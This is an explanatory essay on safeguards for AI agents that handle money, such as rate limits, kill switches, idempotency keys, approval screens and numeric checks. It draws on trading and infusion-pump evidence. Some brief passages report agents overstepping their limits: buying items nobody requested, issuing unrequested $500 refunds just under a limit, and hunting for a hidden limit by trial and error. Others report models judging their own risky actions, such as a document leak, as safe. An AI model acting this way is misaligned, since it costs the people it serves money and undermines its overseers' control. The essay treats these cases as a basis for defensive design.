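Under CME Group's *Messaging Controls*, the exchange rejects new orders from a connection that exceeds 500 messages per second, measured over three seconds, and ends the connection at 750. Messages that fail validation count towards the same limits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which Britain has kept, requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second, though exchanges may keep the limit secret.

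These limits mainly protect the exchange's computers. Knight's trades averaged about 1,500 a second, but a general limit might have been too high to be triggered, because SMARS normally handled at least 1% of all US share trading and spread its orders over several exchanges. A limit for each customer order would have been much more sensitive, since a small order doesn't require 19,000 trades.

An agent's limit can be far lower. Suppose a shop averages six refund requests an hour, each independent of the others. By the Poisson formula, which gives the chance of each possible count, more than 15 requests will arrive in only about one hour in 2,000, so a limit of 15 an hour would rarely delay a customer. Real requests cluster, for example when a faulty batch of lamps brings many complaints at once, but it is also useful to have a person review the refunds at such times.

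FIA recommends that a rate limit never reject a cancellation, because a firm whose program has gone wrong needs to withdraw its orders quickly. CME Group does limit cancellations, but it sets a separate, higher limit for them and rejects them at 1,000 messages per second. Likewise, calls to "cancel payment" should not count toward an agent's limit on "send payment".

### Limits on repetition

Like RTS 6, FIA calls for a limit on automatic repetitions. It caps how often a strategy or identical order can trade and then re-enter the market without human involvement. FIA lets the trading firm set the number, because some strategies legitimately repeat all day.

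Refused actions are worth counting too. CME Group may close a connection after repeated orders with a bad price or quantity, or after repeated requests to resend data. An agent that tries 450000, then 45000, then 4500 is searching for a number the tool will accept, and a person should probably take over by the third attempt.

A system can respond to a broken limit by refusing a single action or by locking out the sender. The *Risk Controls Summary* from Cboe, a US exchange operator, describes both. If an order breaks a limit before it trades, Cboe rejects only that order, and the firm can keep submitting others. If a completed trade takes the firm over a limit, Cboe cancels all of the firm's open orders in that product and rejects new ones until someone resets the control. Lockout suits a faulty agent better, because if the agent has already exceeded a total, the earlier checks missed something.

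### Duplicates and idempotency keys

Suppose the shop's agent requests a $45 refund and the payment processor issues it, but the network fails before the reply arrives, so the agent gets only a timeout. If it tries again, the customer gets $90. But the agent would get the same timeout if the request had never reached the processor, and then giving up would leave the customer with nothing.

Software can look for duplicates by comparing the contents of calls. For instance, it can refuse a second $45 refund to the same customer within an hour. This rule also blocks a legitimate second refund when two lamps are missing, and it lets a duplicate through after the hour is up.

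An idempotency key solves the problem more precisely. It is a unique label that the sender attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. Stripe and many other processors accept such keys. The process has four steps:

1. The application creates a key for the refund and saves it before the first attempt.
2. The processor records the key, makes the refund and stores the result.
3. If the application hears nothing, it sends the same request with the same key.
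4. The processor finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

The processor has to record the key before it pays. Otherwise two copies that arrive together could both go through.

Ordinary code should derive the key from the task, such as "missing lamp 1, order 88213". If the model writes a new key for each attempt, the processor treats every retry as a new refund. With keys derived from the task, the second lamp gets its own key, and the first lamp keeps the same key even if the agent restarts with an empty memory.

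If the processor clearly refuses a payment, the application can safely send a corrected amount with a new key. If the request times out, the application must first find out what happened to it, because both payments could go through if the corrected amount is sent with a new key. Keys also expire, so if a retry waits in a queue for longer than the processor keeps its records, it can cause a second payment.

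Ethereum has a similar protection. Each transaction carries a sequence number, and the network executes only one transaction per number from each account. Resending the same signed transaction doesn't pay twice, but an agent that signs a new one with the next number pays again. A key also can't detect a wrong amount, so if the first call asks for $4,500 by mistake, the key only ensures that the customer gets $4,500 once.

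### Kill switches in markets

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at any or all exchanges. It also requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, because without that information the firm could only stop everything. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders or any subset, though the firm doesn't need one button connected to every system.

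Exchanges have their own kill switch. Under Article 18 of the European Commission's Regulation 2017/584, an exchange must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. This covers cases where the faulty system is also the one that should send the cancellations.

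A kill switch can leave some orders and quotes in place. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, blocking new orders takes less than a second, but cancelling existing ones can take longer. The switch doesn't cancel mass quotes, which are large sets of prices sent in one message, or orders in a closed market. A second guide for programmers, also titled *Kill Switch*, calls the service best-efforts and tells customers to contact the exchange to confirm the status of their orders.

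CME Group's kill switch works at three levels: one connection, one trading firm, or everything a clearing firm guarantees. According to *Enforcing Kill Switch*, each block stays until someone lifts it at the level where it was placed. A trading firm can see a block its clearing firm has imposed but can't remove it.

FIA regards a kill switch as a last resort and suggests it may be redundant where every participant has adequate pre-trade checks. That is reasonable for a single bad order but less convincing for a fault like Knight's, which began after orders had passed most of the firm's checks.

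### A kill switch for an agent

A kill switch has to work outside the model. A message telling the model to stop may go unread while the model waits for a tool, and other programs may already hold calls it wrote.

The first step is to block new calls in the checking layer and revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords or digital tokens that give it access to each service. Doing both is safer because some tokens stay valid until they expire, and the agent may have passed a copy to a helper agent. If another company runs the agent, the shop must be able to cut it off without that company's help. ESMA likewise expects firms that use outside trading algorithms to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent.

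Calls that have already left the model may still be in a queue or waiting for a retry, and a bank may hold others as scheduled payments. Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't cancel a payment the bank has already accepted. If every call identifies the agent and the task, as orders must under RTS 6, the shop can find and cancel the right ones without stopping its other agents.

A stop can also interrupt a sequence of actions halfway. Suppose an agent is moving a shop to a cheaper insurer. If it cancels the old policy first and is stopped before it buys the new one, the shop is uninsured. If it buys first, a stop between the two steps only leaves the shop paying for both policies for a while. The application should record each completed step and the action that would reverse it, so that a person can decide whether to finish the sequence or undo it.

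A kill switch should leave some things in place. A trader may have an open order to sell a share if its price falls too far, and cancelling that order removes the protection. This is why FIA wants automatic cancellation after a lost connection to be optional and says a kill switch may still allow orders that reduce risk. CME Group's switch is stricter and blocks everything except the messages that keep the connection alive. If an agent controls a freezer, the safe state is the last good temperature setting, because cutting the power would spoil the contents. The developer has to choose a safe state for each tool in advance, and give a person separate credentials to adjust it while the agent is locked out.

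The agent must not be able to lift the block. A developer should also test the switch on a copy of the whole system with calls in the queue, and repeat the test after changing the switch. ESMA lists changes to kill-switch logic among the reasons to retest a trading algorithm.

### The loss before a stop

A simple formula estimates how much a fault can cost before someone stops it:

loss = rate × size × reaction time

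Suppose a faulty agent sends $45 refunds to customers who are owed nothing, one every second, and a person stops it after 30 minutes.

60 per minute × $45 × 30 minutes = $81,000

| Situation | Refunds sent | Size of each | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after 30 minutes | 1,800 | $45 | $81,000 |
| Same, with each refund a hundred times too large | 1,800 | $4,500 | $8.1 million |
| Stop after 1 minute | 60 | $45 | $2,700 |
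| Limit of 15 an hour, stop after 30 minutes | 15 | $45 | $675 |
| Limit of 15 an hour, stop after 1 minute | 15 | $45 | $675 |

The faster stop makes no difference in the last row because the agent uses up its hourly allowance in 15 seconds. If the limit instead required four minutes between refunds, the one-minute stop would reduce the loss to one $45 refund.

Reaction time includes noticing the fault, deciding to act and carrying out the stop. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds, and CME Group blocks new orders in less than one second, so people usually cause most of the delay. At Citigroup in 2022, almost 14 minutes passed before the trader's cancellation took effect. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute its staff spent looking for the cause. When a fault is unmistakable, such as a total far above its limit, software should stop the agent before people investigate.

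The formula assumes many small actions. If the first action does all the damage, the loss equals the size of that action, however quickly anyone responds.

### Cancelling erroneous trades

After Knight's orders had traded, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* (2012) reports that the exchange cancelled trades in those stocks at prices 30% or more from the opening price. For Wizzard Software, the cutoff was $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. That cutoff implies an opening price of $3.60, so any purchase at $4.67 stood, although it was almost 30% above the opening price.

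Exchanges are reluctant to cancel trades because the other side has usually done nothing wrong and may already have acted on the trade. Suppose a fund buys 100 shares from the faulty program and then sells them. If the exchange cancels the first trade, the fund has sold shares it doesn't own. FIA therefore prefers to let trades stand or, failing that, to correct the price, which leaves everyone with the same number of shares.

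The US rules have since become stricter. In a notice in the Federal Register (2022), the New York Stock Exchange largely ended reviews of trades made inside the limit up-limit down bands during regular hours. It argued that the bands offer better protection because they prevent bad trades. The exceptions include faulty reference prices and securities that the bands don't cover. A trader who types the wrong quantity at a normal price has no remedy under this rule.

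### Reversibility by type of action

A firm that can't cancel a trade can usually close the position with an opposite trade. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, whereas a payment sent to the wrong person can be lost entirely.

| Action | Before it completes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange trade | The firm can cancel any part that has not traded | The exchange rarely cancels it, but the firm can usually trade out at a loss |
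| Bank payment | The sender can often cancel it while it is scheduled or pending | The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but usually depends on the recipient or the recipient's bank |
| Credit in an exchange's internal ledger | The exchange can delete it | The exchange can reverse it unless the customer has sold or withdrawn the credit |
| Blockchain transfer | The sender can sometimes replace it before the network confirms it | The recipient has to send it back |

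A bank transfer that takes a day leaves time to cancel, while an instant one leaves almost none. Even a right to reclaim the money is of limited use once the recipient has spent it, as Crypto.com found after its mistaken refund.

An internal ledger is the easiest to correct because one company controls every entry. Bithumb corrected its own ledger to recover most of the bitcoin it had credited by mistake. No operator can do this on a public blockchain, though the issuers of some stablecoins can freeze tokens.

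### Actions that no stop can help

A kill switch is useful when a loss builds up over many actions, or when an action takes long enough for someone to intervene. It can't help with a blockchain transfer of a whole wallet, a large instant bank payment, a market order for a thousand times the intended quantity in a heavily traded share, or a drug dose that a pump has already delivered. In these cases, the application must check the number before it sends the call.

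A developer can sometimes make time to cancel a payment by adding a delay. The shop could send refunds of up to $253 immediately and hold larger ones for an hour, during which the kill switch can still cancel them. The delay has to be in the shop's own system, because an instant payment can't be recalled once the bank has it. The delay only helps if a person or program checks the held payments, for example by comparing their total with the value of that week's complaints.

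## Warnings, confirmations and overrides

Holding a large refund for an hour helps only if the reviewer can tell a wrong amount from an unusual one. Most held refunds will be unusual but correct, so the reviewer can easily approve the wrong ones too.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 payment calls a day, and one of them contains a real error. A limit three standard deviations above the median flags 0.135% of the correct calls:

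9,999 × 0.00135 ≈ 13.5 false alarms a day

At best, the limit also catches the error, and one alarm in 14.5, or about 7%, is real. If the daily error is tenfold and the limit catches only 16% of such errors, as in one version of the model of payment sizes, about 1.2% of alarms are real.

A reviewer who approves everything without looking is therefore right at least 93% of the time. The alarms are still worth reading, because an error that turns a $45 refund into $4,500 costs the company $4,455, while 14 or 15 reviews at $2 each cost about $29.

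Running a second check on flagged calls is better than raising the limit, which would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors. If software compares each flagged call with the order record and clears nine in ten of the correct ones, 1.35 false alarms a day remain, and up to 43% of the remaining alarms are real.

### Overridden warnings on infusion pumps

The closest well-studied case is the hospital infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a rate a nurse programs. "Smart" pumps compare the dose with limits set by the hospital. A nurse can override a soft limit but not a hard one.

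*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined about 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit.

| Maximum dose limit | Alerts | Nurse overrode | Nurse cancelled or reprogrammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 10,168 | 8,075 (79%) | 2,093 (21%) |
| Hard | 160 | Not possible | 160 |

Some of the doses that hit a hard limit were 7 to 29 times the maximum. The researchers reviewed 20 of the hard stops and judged that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had probably set a high rate to fill the tubing quickly.

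The soft limits were useful, changing 13 times as many infusions as the hard limits did. But nobody checked how many of the 2,093 changed infusions were errors, and a nurse could restart a cancelled infusion in a basic mode that skips the dose limits.

Alerts were also unevenly spread. In one month, a single patient accounted for 75% of them.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Clinicians overrode about 93% of soft-limit alerts. These pumps produced one alert for every three infusions, compared with about one for every 23 infusion starts in the newborn unit. More frequent alerts may have led to more overrides, but the hospitals differed in too many other ways to be sure.

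Hard limits produced fewer than a tenth of all alerts but 68% of those that Souza and colleagues call "good catches". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch. They all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

Limits also miss errors that leave the dose looking ordinary. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital audit that found 37 wrong infusion rates and 14 wrong drugs. The auditors estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

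A nurse may be raising a dose on purpose and be correct to override the warning, so the override rate doesn't measure how often nurses make errors. Neither pump study measured harm to patients. The nurse also chose the dose and can see the patient. A person who reviews an agent's refund usually hasn't chosen the amount or seen the customer, so they may have less reason to override a warning but also less knowledge to judge it.

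### How people approve agents' actions

People who supervise agents approve most of what they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

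The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated reviewer blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The gap between the testers and the reviewer is very large, even with two caveats: Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects.

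People who want to be careful may still approve an agent's actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time.

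*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested purchases, which are closer to the subject here. In a simulation, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a day of travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the person had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second was asked only about actions a model had flagged, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. The table gives the share of prompts that people approved.

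| Action nobody had requested | Approved individually | Flagged by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The prompts displayed the amounts, so hidden prices can't explain the purchases. Some participants may have liked the idea of a lounge pass, particularly as no real money was involved. In the third group, 81% of the rules required the agent to ask, so they settled little in advance. The last column covers only the prompts that those rules produced.

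Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A shop employee might therefore review proposed refunds better in a single list that gives the reason for each than through 30 separate interruptions.

### Who should answer a warning

The agent that made the call is the easiest reviewer to set up, but usually the worst. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions for risk or correctness. The models tended to rate an action better when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

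A new conversation doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that 14 models were much better at correcting an error in a user's message than the same error in their own answer. But most of these errors were planted. When Tsui presented errors that models had made naturally as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

A misread unit is especially likely to survive a request for confirmation. Suppose a refund tool takes amounts in cents, but the agent believes it takes dollars and sends 45 for a $45 refund. The tool returns a warning that 45 is unusually low and requires confirmation. The agent checks the order, finds that the customer is owed $45, and confirms. The number matches the order, but the agent is wrong about the unit, which the warning didn't mention. A warning that the call will pay $0.45 would directly contradict the agent's belief.

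A second model isn't biased by having produced the answer, but it may misinterpret an unclear tool description in the same way as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge tended to make the same errors.

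The evidence a second model receives also matters. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. An early version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by mistake and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In the example above, that rate of mistaken blocks would produce 40 false alarms a day. Without the tools' results, the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent looked a value up or invented it. A reviewer of refunds therefore needs the order record, and ordinary code should fetch it.

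The user knows what they wanted but may not have the authority to approve it. In a test conversation in *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer returned a $989.70 tablet and confirmed that the refund should go to a Mastercard. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. The checking layer blocked the refund although the customer had confirmed it, and returned the reason to the agent. A customer's confirmation is even less reliable when the error is in their favor, such as a refund of $4,500 instead of $45.

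That leaves an independent operator, such as an employee who can see the order and gains nothing from the payment. In *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), the accountancy body ICAEW recommends that a named person take responsibility for each agent's actions. Software can enforce the separation between the model and the approver. In *Concordat* (2026), a design for agent programs, the model can request a human decision, but only an approver supplied by the application can make it.

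Operators are slow and expensive, and they get tired, as Anthropic's testers did, so they should see only the calls that code and a second model couldn't settle. Some systems also let operators edit an amount before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). An edited amount needs to go through all the checks again, because the operator can mistype it.

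### Error messages that go back to the agent

When a check refuses a call, the agent usually gets a message and tries something else. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) classifies tool errors by what the agent should do next. After a temporary failure, the agent should repeat the call if repeating it is safe. If the message names a wrong argument and its correct value, the agent should correct the argument. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Other errors are ambiguous.

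When a refund exceeds the limit, the amount may be wrong, in which case the agent should correct it, or the amount may be right and the refund needs approval.

Error messages that list the allowed commands can help agents recover. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested two small models on 50 text-based games in which a program rejected impossible commands. With a plain error message, the models won 28% and 16% of the games. Adding the location of the error and the rejected command raised these rates only to 36% and 18%. When the message also listed the allowed commands, the models won 72% and 58%.

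*FOL-Proof* (2026) found a similar pattern when models translated text into formal logic. The models repaired 4.8% of rejected translations when given no explanation, 22.8% when given a diagnosis, and 62.6% when shown acceptable versions. In the last case, a model can succeed by copying an acceptable version without understanding its mistake.

This is a problem for refunds, because the acceptable values are all the amounts up to the limit. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a $1,200 refund when the limit was $500 (*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The agents should have passed the request to a person and paid nothing. No refund exceeded the limit in any of the 60 trials, but in nine of them the agent issued a $500 refund that nobody had requested.

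Only one call above the limit reached the check, so most of these agents probably learned the limit from their instructions rather than from an error message. Removing the limit from error messages is therefore not enough if the agent can read it elsewhere. The researchers work for the company that makes the framework, and they tested a simulated version of it.

Here are three possible replies to a call for 450000 when the limit for lamp refunds is $253.

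| Message | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "Invalid amount." | The agent has to guess, and may try several numbers |
| "The maximum is 25300." | The agent may send 25300, although the customer is owed 4500 |
| "This tool counts in cents, so 450000 means $4,500.00. Read the order again. If the amount is correct, request a review." | The agent learns the unit and has an alternative to sending a smaller number |

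The third message leaves out both the limit and the correct amount. If the application can determine the correct amount with certainty, it should fill it in instead of having the model copy it.

An agent can still find a hidden limit by trial and error, which is another reason to count refusals. Anthropic's system returns the reason for each refusal and tells the agent not to look for a way around it. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system calls in a person.

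### A confirmation screen for an amount

Many approval prompts display the command and not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 reports to uninformative prompts of this kind and 80 to users who had let actions run without approval, with some reports in both groups. A prompt that reads "create_refund, amount: 450000" has the same fault. A better one might look like this:

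```text
Refund:          4,500.00 US dollars
In words:        four thousand five hundred US dollars
Value in call:   450000 cents
Usual amount:    45.00 US dollars for a lamp
Ratio:           100 times the usual amount
Order 88213:     one lamp, 45.00 US dollars
If approved:     cannot be cancelled after one hour
```

The currency needs its full name because several countries use dollars. The unit line exposes a mix-up between dollars and cents. Writing the amount in words makes extra zeros and misread decimal marks easier to notice, since "forty-five" and "four thousand five hundred" look very different. The last line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action.

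The most useful line in a confirmation message may be the ratio of the entered amount to the intended amount. In 2022, a Citigroup trader clicked "OK" on a total that matched the order as entered but was about 3,400 times the intended amount. The software could have displayed that ratio only if someone had recorded the intended amount separately.

Ordinary code has to generate every line of the confirmation screen from the call that will run, because a model writing the text may put "forty-five dollars" above a call for 450000. If the usual amount is unavailable, the screen should clearly show that it is missing and disable approval until someone supplies a reference amount.

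The screen should also be short. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps. Citigroup's pop-up, with 711 warnings, was an extreme case. If one misunderstanding about units triggers alerts on 40 payments, the operator should see a single alert that covers them all.

For the largest payments, the operator could type the amount from the order record before seeing the agent's figure, and the software could compare the two. This takes longer, but the operator can't do it by reflex. None of these studies compared ways of displaying an amount, so these suggestions are reasoned guesses.

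### Choosing between hard and soft blocks

A hard block works no matter how tired or rushed the reviewer is. This matters most for enormous errors, which are so rare that nobody expects them.

The argument for soft blocks is that unusual amounts are sometimes right. People who can't get legitimate work past a control tend to go around it. In the newborn unit, the pumps' library lacked some fluids that nurses needed, and nurses ran about 13% of infusions in basic mode, where the dose limits don't apply.

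Like hospitals, a company can set a soft limit near the edge of the normal range and a hard limit well beyond it. For the shop's lamps, the soft limit might be $253 and the hard limit $450, ten times the usual refund. If refunds follow the model of payment sizes, the hard limit would block about one in 32,000 correct lamp refunds and nearly all hundredfold errors.

The agent should not be able to lift any block. Who else can lift it, if anyone, should depend on how large the possible loss is and whether the company can recover it.

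| Amount | Company can reverse the action | Company cannot reverse the action |
|---|---|---|
| Within the normal range | Send | Send |
| Above the soft limit | Send and add to a daily review | Hold for an operator |
| Above the hard limit | Hold for an operator | Refuse, unless two people approve it through a separate procedure |

The limits should reflect the money at stake as well as the ratio. A $4 payment that should have been 40 cents is ten times too large, but correcting it isn't worth an operator's time. An action counts as reversible only if someone will notice the mistake while it can still be reversed. A wrong payment that the company can cancel only within an hour belongs in the right-hand column if the next review is the next morning.

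If an operator approves every held payment for months, either the soft limit is too low or the operator has stopped reading. The company can tell which by occasionally adding a fake refund with an obvious error. The software discards the fake even if the operator approves it. Adding one a day would also raise the share of alarms that should end in a refusal from about 7% to 13%.

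## Numeric checks in an agent's tool layer

Software should run every check it can before an operator sees a refund. The simplest way to do this is with a single function in the checking layer, the code between the model and the tool. The function tests each call, then allows it, refuses it, or holds it for an operator.

### The checking procedure

Here is such a function for the shop's refund tool. "Task" means the information about the job that the application has without relying on the model, such as the customer, the order and the approved amount.

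```text
function check(call, task):
    amount    = parse_decimal(call.amount)
    currency  = look_up(call.currency, tool.currencies)
    base      = to_base_units(amount, currency)

    if base < tool.floor or base > tool.hard_limit:    refuse
    if the fields of the call contradict each other:   refuse
    reference = fetch_reference(task)
    if base is too far from reference:                 refuse
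    if not reserve(base, task.total, agent.total):     refuse

    if base > tool.soft_limit:                         hold
    otherwise:                                         allow

if any step fails or lacks data:                       refuse
in every case:                                         log
```

| Step | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the number | One documented format | The text is valid but means something else in the source document |
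| Require a unit | A list of permitted units | The model names the wrong unit |
| Convert once | The payment processor's own multipliers | Another program converts the result again |
| Test type and range | A floor and a maximum for this kind of action | The wrong number is an ordinary size |
| Test identities | At least two related fields | The fields are wrong in the same way |
| Test the reference value | A current record that the model can't edit | The record is old, or belongs to another order |
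| Test running totals | A ledger that survives restarts | The agent spends through a tool the ledger doesn't cover |
| Allow, hold or refuse | An operator with time to look | The operator approves out of habit |
| Log | Storage that the agent can't edit | Nobody reads the log |

The function reserves money only after the other tests, so a call that fails one of them doesn't tie up part of the budget. If an operator rejects a held refund, the application has to release the reservation. After a timeout, it should keep the reservation until it knows whether the payment went through.

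The application should build the payment request from `base`, the number it has checked. If it forwards the model's original text instead, the next program may parse that text differently, and the customer gets an amount the application never checked.

Running the remaining tests after one fails also helps, because the ratio of the amount to the reference often identifies the mistake. A ratio of exactly 100 suggests a mix-up between dollars and cents, 2.2 suggests pounds and kilograms, and a ratio close to the day's exchange rate suggests the wrong currency.

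### Exact parsing and a single conversion

The parser should accept one format and reject everything else. For US dollars, a good format is digits, a decimal point and exactly two more digits.

| Text in the call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "45.00" | Accept | Correct form |
| "4500" | Refuse | No decimals, so it may be in cents |
| "1.234" | Refuse | Three decimals, so it may come from a German invoice |
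| "1,234.00" | Refuse | Contains a comma |
| "4500.00" | Accept | Correct form, although the customer is owed $45 |

Requiring decimals helps catch amounts that a model has converted to cents, because the model will usually write "4500", which fails. The required number of decimal places has to depend on the currency, since "1.234" is a valid amount in Bahraini dinars. The error message should include an example of the right format, because a strict parser with an undocumented format mostly rejects correct numbers, as it did in Atta-Duncan's test of scientific notation.

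The parser also has to keep the number exact. Many programs store numbers in binary floating point, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. If such a program converts 19.99 to cents by multiplying by 100, it gets 1998.9999999999998, and if it then drops the fraction, it refunds a cent too little. Decimal arithmetic, which most programming languages offer, gives 1999.

Large whole numbers have a similar problem. If an agent tries to send its whole balance of 4399312393802940721 base units and the software reads that as a floating-point number, it becomes 4399312393802940928. The extra 207 base units are worth almost nothing, but they make the transfer larger than the balance, so it fails. Sending the number as text avoids this, as long as no program along the way converts it to a floating-point number.

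Converting dollars to cents twice is the more expensive mistake, and it probably caused the 300-trillion-token error at Paxos. If a developer defines dollars and cents as separate types, the compiler rejects any code that treats cents as dollars, including code that would multiply them by 100 a second time.

### Tool designs that prevent errors

A tool's arguments determine which mistakes the model can make. These are four ways to ask for the same $45 refund.

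| Argument | The model writes | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| `amount`, an integer | 4500 | Wrong unit, wrong scale, wrong amount |
| `amount_cents`, an integer | 4500 | Wrong scale, wrong amount, and the wrong unit less often |
| `amount` as text, with `currency` | "45.00", "USD" | Wrong scale, wrong amount, wrong currency |
| `order_line`, a code | "88213-1" | Wrong order line |

The name `amount_cents` takes no extra work and shows the model the unit in every call, but the model still has to multiply by 100. If the model passes a decimal string and a currency code instead, ordinary code does the multiplication. The fourth design is the safest for a full refund because the application looks up the price, but it doesn't work for a partial refund that depends on a judgement, such as compensation for a scratched desk.

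Quantity and value also need different types. The Citigroup trader could enter 58 million in either size field because both accepted a bare number. If each field had required a unit in the text, a field for index units would have rejected "58000000 USD".

An alternative is to have one size field with a label:

```json
"size": { "kind": "value", "amount": "5000.00", "currency": "USD" }
```

This prevents a model from filling in the wrong one of two similar fields, but the model can still choose the wrong label. If it writes 5,000 shares instead of $5,000, the call is well formed, so the tool layer can catch the error only by checking the call against the trader's original instruction.

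Code that converts temperatures similarly needs to distinguish a setting from a change. A setting of 72 °F is 22.2 °C. A change of 4 °F is a change of 2.2 °C, but code that treats the 4 as a setting subtracts 32 first and gets −15.6 °C.

### Minimum, maximum and multipleOf

JSON Schema can express some of these rules. For lamp refunds between $8 and $253, the entry would be:

```json
"amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 800, "maximum": 25300 }
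```

A third keyword, `multipleOf`, requires the value to be a multiple of a given number. It suits amounts in Icelandic krónur, which Stripe requires to be written with two extra zeros. If the agent omits the zeros for 2,350 krónur, a schema with `multipleOf` set to 100 rejects 2350. But it accepts 2300, so a customer who should pay 2,300 krónur pays 23. The keyword is also unreliable with decimal fractions. A simple checker that divides 0.3 by 0.1 in floating point gets 2.9999999999999996 and wrongly rejects 0.3 as a multiple of 0.1.

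The standard keywords can't multiply a quantity by a price or look up an order. An application could generate a new schema for each task, with a maximum of 4500 for the missing lamp, for example. But if it already has the exact amount, it could fill in that value itself instead of setting a limit.

Some API specifications give a numeric limit only in an argument's description, not in the schema. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google Calendar, which returns at most 250 entries per page but sets no `maximum` for that argument in its specification. Software that reads only the schema can't enforce such a limit, so a developer who imports another company's specification should search the descriptions too.

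A model provider may not enforce numerical limits in a schema, and Anthropic's structured outputs don't. A developer can test another provider by setting the schema's `maximum` to 10,000 and instructing the model to write 20,000. An error means the provider doesn't support the `maximum` keyword, and a reply of 20,000 means it ignores the keyword. A number within the limit suggests enforcement, but the model may simply have followed the schema, so the developer should repeat the test with several instructions.

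Enforcing a size limit during generation can hide an error that a later test could catch. Suppose a schema allows at most three digits before the decimal point, and the model would otherwise write "4500.00" for a refund that should be $45.00. Once the model has written "450", the software permits only a decimal point, so the refund becomes $450.00. That looks more plausible than $4,500 but is still ten times too large. It is safer to enforce the number's format during generation and test its size afterwards.

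### Constrained decoding

Strict schema modes use constrained decoding. The model writes one token at a time, and before each one, the software blocks every token that would break the schema's rules.

Maninger and colleagues tested it on calls to web services. They translated the services' specifications into rules and had open models write code for 395 tasks involving Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. In the easier version, the prompt contained the right address and the model only had to supply the arguments.

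| Result on the easier version | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with arguments the service doesn't define | 39% | 0% |
| Correct calls | 26% | 57% |
| Code that runs | 98% | 85% |

Constrained decoding more than doubled the share of correct calls, and every model improved. About 28% of the constrained calls still ran but were wrong. The best constrained model, Code Llama 70B, got 72% right, compared with 59% for GPT-4o without constraints.

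Their more detailed results separate argument names from values. When a constrained model chose a correct argument name, it also supplied the correct value 65% to 98% of the time, with a median of 96% across the 23 models, all of which are at least two years old. Many of these values are text, so the percentages don't measure numeric accuracy alone. The rules covered only data types. The researchers left out ranges, such as 0 to 100, because they thought type checks already covered most mistakes in values. That may be true for calendars, but it is a poor assumption for payments.

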